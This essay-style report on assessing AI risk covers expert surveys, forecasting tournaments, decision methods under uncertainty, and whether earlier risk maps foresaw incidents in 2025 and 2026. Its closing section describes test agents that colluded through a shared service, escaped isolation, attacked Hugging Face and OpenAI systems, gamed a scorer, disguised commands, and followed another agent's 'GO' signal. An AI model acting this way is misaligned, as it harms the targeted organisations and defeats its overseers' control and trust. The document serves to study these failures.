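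If the "normal technology" argument is right, this problem is worse in one respect. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations adopt new tools slowly. A hospital would be equally slow to adopt defensive tools, while a criminal can use new tools without anyone's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers can skip the slow adoption process, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

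Their main reply is that AI also speeds up defence. In 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for software flaws, reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit one. Developers can also give defenders a new model before releasing it to everyone. The reply is more convincing for software, where a patch can reach millions of computers in days, than for biology. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

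Defences take time to build, which is another reason to start early, whatever one thinks AI will become. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong essay, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that AI is normal technology but suggests that their policy conclusions may be right for the opposite reason. If AI is abnormal and adversaries are gaining offensive abilities quickly, slowing defenders would be especially dangerous.

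### How advocates read the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, which gave both sides new evidence. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan call the incidents primarily a security problem. They argue that known control methods, which restrict a model from outside, would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A Bloomberg editorial, reprinted as The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), similarly blames flaws in oversight and engineering more than mysterious new abilities. In Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem*, a technology law scholar objects that the word "rogue" suggests the companies could have done little, although computer scientists have known for decades that software may pursue a goal by any means its makers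 fail to rule out.

James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, agrees that the escapes were foreseeable. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), he says that his field had long warned of them, and that some people had dismissed the danger as science fiction as recently as the year before. He still finds the breaches "quite concerning" and worries about similar attacks on power grids or financial markets. He also points out that outsiders can't fully verify the companies' accounts. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) thinks that autonomous hacking could be the most destabilising kind of AI hacking, and that the trend can continue without a major breakthrough.

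These readings are more compatible than they sound. A failure can have an ordinary cause and still do great damage, especially if companies keep neglecting precautions while their agents become more capable. Kapoor and Narayanan also consider control an unsolved problem, and say it will need much more investment to keep pace. They disagree with many AI safety researchers about where additional money should go. Those researchers see a crisis of alignment and expect agents to learn to hide their reasoning, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan think spending on outside controls will achieve more.

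The incidents also exposed a weakness in Kapoor and Narayanan's original argument, because the agents did their damage during testing, before anyone had deployed them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little attention to this stage, trusted companies too much to take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They still think the incidents support their view that warnings come early, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. But the incidents are also consistent with the rival view, in which later agents will cover their tracks better.

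### Mapping weak points and recovery times

Planning for resilience requires a map of what could break and how quickly it could recover. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose one for whole countries, with three kinds of indicator:

- **Vulnerability** covers background conditions, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
- **Coping capacity** covers what helps immediately after a shock, such as emergency teams, or the share of organisations that install patches.
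- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term changes, such as training more security specialists or screening orders for DNA.

They tried it on Australia using public data and suggested several improvements, including better medical stockpiles and stricter security practices across government. But they couldn't tell whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience a country needs. Many of the sources were rankings, which showed only how Australia compared with other countries. The team also found no cybersecurity index with usable detail, and some of the proposed indicators are crude. One estimates the supply of security professionals from the number of people who use GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

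A single hospital can measure its resilience more directly by taking the list of critical functions and dependencies from a sector assessment and adding how long each function took to restore in the last drill. Suppose the hospital can manage for six hours without electronic records and can restore them from a backup in four. If staff can't open the records until an outside login service recovers, which takes ten hours, the hospital has a four-hour gap that its backup test would not reveal. Outside dependencies also delayed flights in New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail.

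Such a map can also reveal a risk that nobody has named. If a hospital could once manage for six hours without its triage model, but three years later can manage for only two, it has become more vulnerable. Its managers can then look for the reason, which might be lost skills, fewer staff or a new dependence on another system. The map is much less useful for an engineered pandemic or a permanent seizure of power. There may be no recovery from such a harm for a drill to time, so assessors still have to work out in advance how it could begin.

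## Can the probability of an unprecedented harm be estimated?

Researchers can work out how a disaster could begin without knowing how likely it is, and AI catastrophes have no base rate. Estimates of their probability come mostly from surveys of experts, as *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* observed in 2022. Some researchers think governments need such estimates to set priorities. Others consider the numbers guesswork and don't want policy to depend on them.

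### A survey of 272 experts

The MIT AI Risk Repository doesn't record how likely or how severe its risks are. Saeri, Graham and colleagues therefore asked experts to judge all 24 of its subdomains in a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025. They published the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. Each had worked on AI risk for at least two years or made at least three substantial research contributions. The researchers invited 826 people from their database or on the recommendation of other experts, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others applied through a public form or heard about the study through professional networks. About 45% of those who named their employer worked at universities, and only nine people worked at leading AI companies.

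Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. A fraud expert might put 10 points on minor harm, 50 on substantial, 35 on severe and 5 on catastrophic (invented figures). The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which are shown here.

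| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
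| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Participants rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make reasonable, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers kept the second description short because they feared that details would steer the answers. As a result, one expert may have pictured strict licensing and another a few voluntary audits.

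Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, according to the average estimate. The next table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
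| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

Five risks stayed above 10% even with mitigations: the three in the table at 11% or 12%, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%. The largest reductions were for risks that started high, which may mean that experts think those risks are easier to reduce or that the estimates had further to fall.

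### Who suffers and who is responsible

The participants rated information, national security and finance as the most vulnerable of 14 sectors. Health care also scored high for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI, with a median of 4 out of 5.

They also compared how vulnerable seven groups were with how responsible each was for dealing with the risks. People who use AI and people affected by its decisions scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability on nearly every risk, but the affected people mostly scored 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it, such as regulators, mostly scored 4 or 5 for responsibility. If a triage model misses a woman's heart attack, she suffers the harm, but the company that built the model and the regulator that allowed it had more power to prevent that harm.

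Airline passengers also depend on others for their safety, since they can die in crashes that only engineers and regulators can prevent. Mandatory standards and the threat of lawsuits give engineers a reason to take care. Saeri and colleagues think that such arrangements are new or missing for AI, and that a developer who slows down for safety loses ground to competitors.

Some participants thought users deserved more of the blame. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife, arguing that if the law held manufacturers responsible for stabbings, they would make blunt knives and a determined attacker would pick up a club. More data would not settle this disagreement, because it is partly about what people owe one another, but data could do more to settle who is vulnerable.

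### What counts as a catastrophe, and how many there might be

On this scale, a loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies, so a 10% chance of catastrophe is not necessarily a 10% chance of millions of deaths. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already do more damage than that every year. The percentage looks like the one in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, from September 2026, but that headline refers to human extinction, while a catastrophe on this scale might be a few years of very costly fraud.

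The published scale also doesn't specify whether yearly losses add up. One participant predicted that governments would struggle to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic if the losses are added together. If each year counts separately, the loss falls into a gap in the scale between $10 billion and $100 billion. Another participant asked whether to count all harm from a biased AI system or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. Two experts with identical beliefs could therefore have given very different ratings. The ratings for AI welfare are even harder to interpret, because the scale didn't include harm to AI systems.

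Each figure is also an average, which can hide wide disagreement. If 80 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and 20 put it at 80%, the average is 20%, four times what most of them estimated. Saeri and colleagues report that participants disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale. They set a test of consensus for vulnerability and responsibility, but not for these estimates.

Someone who sees eighteen risks of 10% might conclude that a catastrophe is almost certain. If the eighteen were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be

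1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

But if all eighteen were the same event, the chance would be only 10%. With the survey's actual estimates, full overlap would put the chance near the largest single estimate, about 21.5%. The participants never gave a joint probability, and the researchers warn against combining the figures (GlobeNewswire, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026).

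The risks are likely to overlap a lot. If a developer rushes to beat a rival and releases an AI model that helps someone build a biological weapon, the resulting attack could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Different risks can also share a cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI becomes extremely powerful by 2030, and that each of the eighteen risks has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does and no chance if it doesn't. Each risk then has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 20%.

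Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, argues in the press release that the nuclear power and aviation industries would not tolerate risks of this size. He is right about those industries, but their engineers can support their figures with tests and operating records. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as a summary of expert belief, and accept that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI. They report that the results agree with forecasting websites to within an order of magnitude, a standard that would count 15% and 1.5% as agreement.

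### Experts and superforecasters

The participants in the Delphi study know about AI risk, but most have no record of accurate prediction. For an earlier project, described in *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited both 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate on short-term questions. From June to October 2022 they made forecasts, explained them and tried to improve one another's.

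*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median estimates of experts and superforecasters for threats of every kind, including nuclear war and pandemics. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were especially pessimistic about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates.

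These estimates are not directly comparable with the Delphi study's. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant around 800 million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues give its forecasts for 2030 as between 0.01% and 0.35%. Some of the difference between those figures and 20% must come from how catastrophe was defined, though nobody can say how much.

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, FRI compared them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

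| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts may have done better on AI because they expected faster change in everything, rather than because they understood AI better. They also expected more progress in climate technology, and there they were further off than the superforecasters. They predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

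In both groups, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that nothing would change and another that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. This supports asking many people, as the Delphi study did, and comparing their answer with a simple extrapolation of current trends.

FRI also found almost no relationship between forecasters' short-term accuracy and how worried they were about the long term, so we can't yet use short-term accuracy to tell whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. Still, given the errors about AI, anyone who thought a catastrophe unlikely because they believed powerful AI was far away now has less reason to think so.

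### Eight weeks of argument about AI

Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at FRI wanted to know whether the two sides in the tournament had just not listened to each other. They organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

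A worried group and a sceptical group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these small changes often had little to do with the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

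Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates. Suppose a participant who puts the risk at 25% considers a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". She would lower her estimate to 6.2% after a "yes" and raise it to 29.7% after a "no". She would learn something from either answer, even though the two estimates, weighted by the chance of each answer, still average 25%.

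The most useful question for narrowing the gap was whether the evaluators now at METR would find AI capable of acting autonomously, including avoiding attempts to shut it down. But participants expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The groups came much closer to agreeing when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or wellbeing. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm at 30% and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon harm would come. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

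### The objection that nobody can know

Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates like these should not guide policy. They argue that a probability deserves trust if it is based on past cases, a theory or a record of good forecasting, and that the probability of an AI catastrophe is based on none of these.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers, known as a reference class. For AI, it is unclear which cases are similar. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, which suggests a low risk, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, which suggests a high one. Both comparisons have some merit, and there is no larger set of cases to show which is better.

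A theory can sometimes replace past cases. For example, engineers can calculate the load that would break an unbuilt bridge because they understand how steel behaves. No comparable theory connects an AI model's training to the fall of a government. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were useful for forecasting.

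The remaining way to judge an estimate is by the forecaster's record. If it rains on about 100 of the 1,000 days when a forecaster gave a 10% chance of rain, people can rely on her next 10% forecast. Nobody can test a forecast of extinction that way, and FRI's results show that accuracy on short-term questions is so far no substitute for such a test.

This objection is more careful than the complaint that AI extinction is "a purely hypothetical risk", a phrase *Big bang, low bar* quotes from the *Washington Post*. Every unprecedented harm, including an engineered pandemic, is hypothetical until it happens. Someone could accept that AI might cause a catastrophe and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody can usefully estimate its probability. Their objection applies to a very low estimate such as 0.12% as much as to one of 20%.

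### What a decision already assumes

The main reply is that a decision can depend on a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would certainly prevent a loss of $100 billion. It pays for itself on average if the yearly chance of that loss is above 1%. A government that rejects the safeguard is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it has never estimated it.

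In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI research director Ezra Karger says that politicians who hold hearings on AI already assume the risks are big enough to matter, but few state what they believe. If experts and forecasters publish their estimates, he argues, others can at least explain where they differ.

The reply is right that nobody can avoid judging how likely a harm is, but it doesn't follow that an expert's 10% is better than a minister's hunch. A decision also reveals very little about how likely the person making it thought the harm was. The minister may have rejected the safeguard because she doubted it would work. If she thought it had only an even chance of preventing the loss, the dividing line would rise from 1% to 2%.

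According to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority after informal conversations, although others in the organisation thought that neither expert surveys nor extrapolation could reliably predict breakthroughs. So it decided without a reliable estimate. But it must have judged the danger large enough to justify the money, and stating that judgement as a figure would have made it easier to criticise.

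It is often enough to know whether the probability is above or below a threshold. If all credible estimates are between 5% and 20%, the $1 billion safeguard is worth buying whatever the exact figure. If they range from 0.12% to 20%, the disagreement affects whether to buy it. Some of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration considered even a 1% risk high, and one thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance.

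Very small probabilities can cause a different problem, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Anyone can claim that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world, multiply that by a vast number of future lives, and demand that the experiment stop. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* recommends that before acting on such a claim, people should be confident that the probability is at least some minimum and look for other dangers of similar size. The sceptics' 0.12% is not tiny in this sense. With eight billion people alive, a 0.12% chance of losing nearly all of them is an average loss of about 9.6 million lives, though this calculation relies on the kind of number that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

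### Bands, bounds, rankings and robust choices

Analysts who distrust single figures can use a band, such as "between 1% and 10%". Bands suit cases where most people roughly agree. They do little to settle a dispute between estimates of 0.12% and 20%, because the two sides would choose bands far apart. A band from 5% to 25% also wouldn't separate the Delphi study's five most severe risks, since all of them fall within it, with or without mitigations.

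A bound on a probability gives only its highest or lowest plausible value. Kaplan and Garrick hoped to put an upper bound on the probability of unimagined accidents from the fact that none had yet happened. This works poorly for AI. Suppose the world has had AI agents as capable as today's for three years without a catastrophe. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 63% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of three years without one, so the record rules out very little. If a hundred hospitals each used a triage model for three years without a serious failure, the upper bound would be much lower, about 1% a year for each hospital, as long as their failures were independent. But there is only one world to observe, and a new AI model may make the earlier years irrelevant.

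A ranking avoids percentages but still depends on how people define harm. The five highest severity scores in the Delphi study differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale, so their order means almost nothing. When participants chose the three risks that worried them most, overreliance ranked eighth, compared with twentieth by severity. A ranking also can't show whether the top risk is worth spending money on, and a hospital's ranking may differ from a government's.

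Some dangers may call for a ban rather than an estimate of their probability. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of "red lines" for AI partly to treaties against chemical weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable at any level. A ban suits an act that inspectors can recognise, such as building a weapon, much better than it suits power centralisation, where the harm builds up from thousands of ordinary business decisions.

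A decision-maker can also look for a choice that works reasonably well in many possible futures. Specialists in "deep uncertainty", where people can't agree on the probabilities or even on how events would unfold, often recommend this. Suppose a hospital is choosing how to protect its patient records. The table shows each option's total cost in millions of dollars, including the protection itself. All figures are invented.

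| Option | Few attacks | Serious attacks | Extreme attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra protection | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Offline backups | 1 | 3 | 60 |
| A complete second records system | 15 | 16 | 20 |

One method calculates each option's "regret", which is how much more it costs than the best option for the same future. If extreme attacks occur, a hospital with only backups pays $60 million when it could have paid $20 million, so its regret is $40 million. The worst regret is $80 million with no extra protection, $40 million with backups and $15 million with the second system. A hospital that wants to minimise its worst regret would buy the second system.

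The manager has used no probabilities, but she decided to include extreme attacks. If she removes that column, the worst regret falls to $1 million for backups and stays at $15 million for the second system, so the method would recommend backups. If she keeps it, the method recommends the second system even if extreme attacks have a one-in-a-million chance, although that system has a lower average cost than backups only if the chance is above about 25%. Her choice therefore depends on a rough judgement of likelihood, even though she doesn't need a precise estimate.

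### What evidence could settle the dispute

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts arguments about AI risk by whether they rest on definitions, facts, causes or morals. This helps separate the parts of the dispute that evidence could settle from those it couldn't.

Unclear definitions are the easiest problem to fix. A future survey could ask about deaths and money separately, state whether losses add up over the years, and have participants estimate only the harm that AI adds. It could also ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe. If the experts' answers then came close to the superforecasters', much of the apparent disagreement would have come from reading the questions differently.

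More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has declared that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The Delphi participants also gave probabilities for harms below the catastrophic level, which researchers could compare with actual deaths and losses. If a panel had greatly overestimated severe harms, its estimates for catastrophic harms would deserve less trust.

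Five years without a catastrophe might be only weak evidence about whose estimates are right, however, because the risks may overlap. Suppose one expert gives each of the 18 risks a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in that time, and another gives each 1%. If the risks are independent, the first expert should put the chance of no catastrophe at 15% and the second at 83%. After five years without one, someone who began undecided between them should be about 85% confident in the second expert. If the risks overlap completely, the two chances are 90% and 99%, and the same person should be only 52% confident. A joint estimate for all the risks would therefore make a survey easier to test and to read.

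Evidence about causes could arrive sooner, because researchers can test separate steps, such as whether AI agents resist shutdown. This works only if both sides state beforehand how much each result would change their estimates. The adversarial collaboration suggests that most single results would change them little, although one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

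No experiment can show how much a society should give up to avoid a small chance of disaster. Two people could agree that the risk is 1% and still disagree about whether to delay an AI model that might help cure diseases.

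## Did earlier assessments foresee the harms of 2025 and 2026?

Researchers published lists of AI risks years ago, and some of the harms they listed have since happened. Comparing those lists with later events is one way to test how well risk mapping works, though it can't yet test forecasts of human extinction. This section uses four cases: an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, chatbots that allegedly reinforced delusions or self-harm, and the wave of AI disinformation that many people expected in the 2024 elections.

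### How to grade an old list

A fair test uses only documents published before the event. It also grades how specific each warning was, because a vague warning is easier to get right than a precise one. Suppose a fault disables the triage model in three neighbouring hospitals on the same night. If a hospital's risk list included only "computer problems", it identified the harm in general terms. If it included the risk of hospitals renting the same model, it identified the mechanism, and its readers could have chosen different suppliers. If it included neither, it missed the harm.

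The test must also count warnings about harms that did not occur. A list of every conceivable disaster would include every harm that did occur, but nobody could use it to decide what to prepare for.

The oldest map tested here is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). It grew out of a workshop in Oxford and sketches 19 kinds of attack using technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. It covers only deliberate harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sets out which dangerous abilities and tendencies developers should test for. It defines "extreme" as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable political disruption. The other maps are the first frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI (both late 2023) and the first version of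 the MIT AI Risk Repository (August 2024).

These maps are not independent. Five people worked on both the 2018 report and the 2023 paper, and the Repository includes the 2023 paper among its sources.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what the models could do. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. Some tasks turned out to be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

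Each agent was meant to work alone, without internet access. But the agents found a way to leave each other messages in a software service they shared, and used flaws in that service to get online. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

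Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists some of the damage. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack could not have raised their scores. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's data for the answers to their test, but Wijk and colleagues found that this was mostly wrong.

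OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training, in which agents had sometimes earned rewards after getting around restrictions. The agents also rarely gave up on impossible tasks and adopted goals from one another. One agent stopped because the attack seemed unauthorised, then resumed when another agent, which had no authority either, posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part.

The outside investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. There were about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran. The number of messages is therefore more certain than why 700 agents acted as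 they did.

Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release, Axios reported. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

### A warning about the test itself

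One map, by Shevlane and colleagues, included "harms during the course of evaluation" among four hazards of testing. They mentioned a test in which researchers had used GPT-4 to send deceptive messages to a person hired online, and warned that a badly run test of whether a model can spread copies of itself could end with the model doing so. They also listed the ability to break out of a computing environment through a flaw in the underlying system.

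Their advice fits the incident closely. They told developers to treat the model itself as a possible attacker, isolate it, tightly control and monitor its network access, and be ready to disable it quickly. Two of the paper's 21 authors worked at OpenAI.

The paper described only part of the mechanism. It mentioned collusion between AI systems as something to test for, but not a thousand separate agents working together to cheat on a test. It also warned that a model might behave well during a test and badly afterwards, but in July 2026 the agents behaved worse in the test than they probably would have in public use. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it normally puts around ChatGPT could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test.

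The 2018 report excluded unintended harm, so it missed this case. The company frameworks covered the harm only in general terms, under cyberattacks and autonomous models. The Repository also covered models that pursue their own goals or break out of their environment. But only 10% of its 777 risks arose before deployment, compared with 65% after it, so a reader might easily have concluded that the danger begins at deployment.

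Even a specialist who knew about the attack underestimated it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, one of the three investigators, lists five things she had wrong when she began, after OpenAI had announced its involvement. She had imagined a few agents escaping separately to steal answers, and did not expect large teams or agents that risked failing their own tasks to help the others. Her surprise suggests that someone could have read the 2023 warning, agreed with it, and still prepared for something much smaller, although it does not test forecasting because she wrote down no prediction before the attack.

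### The spying campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. People chose the targets, and AI did most of the tactical work. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but published little that outsiders could use to check that figure.

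Brundage and colleagues had described the mechanism more than seven years earlier. They expected both criminals and states to mount attacks using AI, either alone or together with people, to choose targets, avoid detection and react when a target changed its behaviour. This was a good warning for a hospital deciding whether such attacks were possible.

It was much less useful for deciding when to act. Brundage and colleagues cited a survey at the Black Hat security conference in which 62% of respondents thought attackers would use AI within 12 months. There was no publicly documented case at the time. Anthropic called the 2025 campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human involvement.

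This does not prove the 62% wrong. The survey asked about any use of AI, which is a much easier condition to meet, and attackers may have used AI in 2018 without anyone noticing. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that it can be hard to tell whether a successful attack relied on AI, human labour or simple automation. But people could not learn from the prediction if they could not tell within the year whether it had come true.

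### Chatbots and people in crisis

In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Other families have made similar claims against AI companies. Journalists and psychiatrists have described people whose delusions grew stronger during long conversations with a chatbot that kept agreeing with them.

It is hard to say how often chatbots cause such harm, because lawsuits contain unproven allegations and some people turn to a chatbot because they are already ill. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. This estimate doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot helped or made worse. To find that out, researchers would have to compare them with similar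 people who did not use a chatbot.

The Repository described this danger before the lawsuit. In their summary of overreliance, Slattery and colleagues gave the example of a person in a mental health crisis who asks for therapy from an AI system to which they feel connected, and whose life is at risk if it gives destructive advice. That example covers how self-harm could happen, but the warning about delusions was less complete. The Repository did mention training that makes models too agreeable, but listed it as a cause of misinformation, in a different domain from overreliance. A reader would have had to combine the two to see that an agreeable chatbot could reinforce a delusion.

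The Repository's entry came before the cases of 2025, but the harm had probably already begun when it was written. In March 2023 Belgian newspapers had reported the suicide of a man who had spent weeks talking to a chatbot about his fears.

The other maps did not include this harm. Brundage and colleagues foresaw that chatbots could win people's trust through long conversations, but they were thinking of criminals using chatbots to deceive victims. The 2023 paper and the company frameworks focused on very large harms, and a chatbot that hurts people one at a time may never cross that threshold, however many people it hurts.

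Only 24% of the documents in the first Repository covered overreliance and unsafe use, while 41% covered disinformation, surveillance and influence on a large scale, the risk that worried many people most before the 2024 elections.

### The election wave that mostly failed to appear

In January 2024, with elections due in many countries, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. The fear was reasonable, since Brundage and colleagues had already described fake videos of political leaders and messages tailored to individual voters in swing districts, and by 2024 both were cheap to make. That January, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the primary.

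Later studies found much less AI-made election misinformation than people had feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined political content made with AI during that year's elections. About half of the 78 examples were not meant to deceive anyone. For the rest, they argued that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers identified around major elections.

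Neither source is neutral, since Kapoor and Narayanan were already sceptical of such fears and Meta has an interest in playing down misinformation on its platforms. A collection of known fakes also leaves out private messages and undetected fakes, and a count of posts does not show how many votes they changed. Still, a wave of fakes large enough to dominate the elections should have been visible in at least one of the two sources.

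The alarm about 2024 was mostly false. The maps are less to blame, because none of them said the wave would come that year. The Repository appeared after the elections in India, Britain and the European Parliament, so the American election in November was the only one of the year's biggest contests that could test it. The wave may still come, but a warning with no date can never be proved false, and it gives election officials little help in deciding when to spend their budgets.

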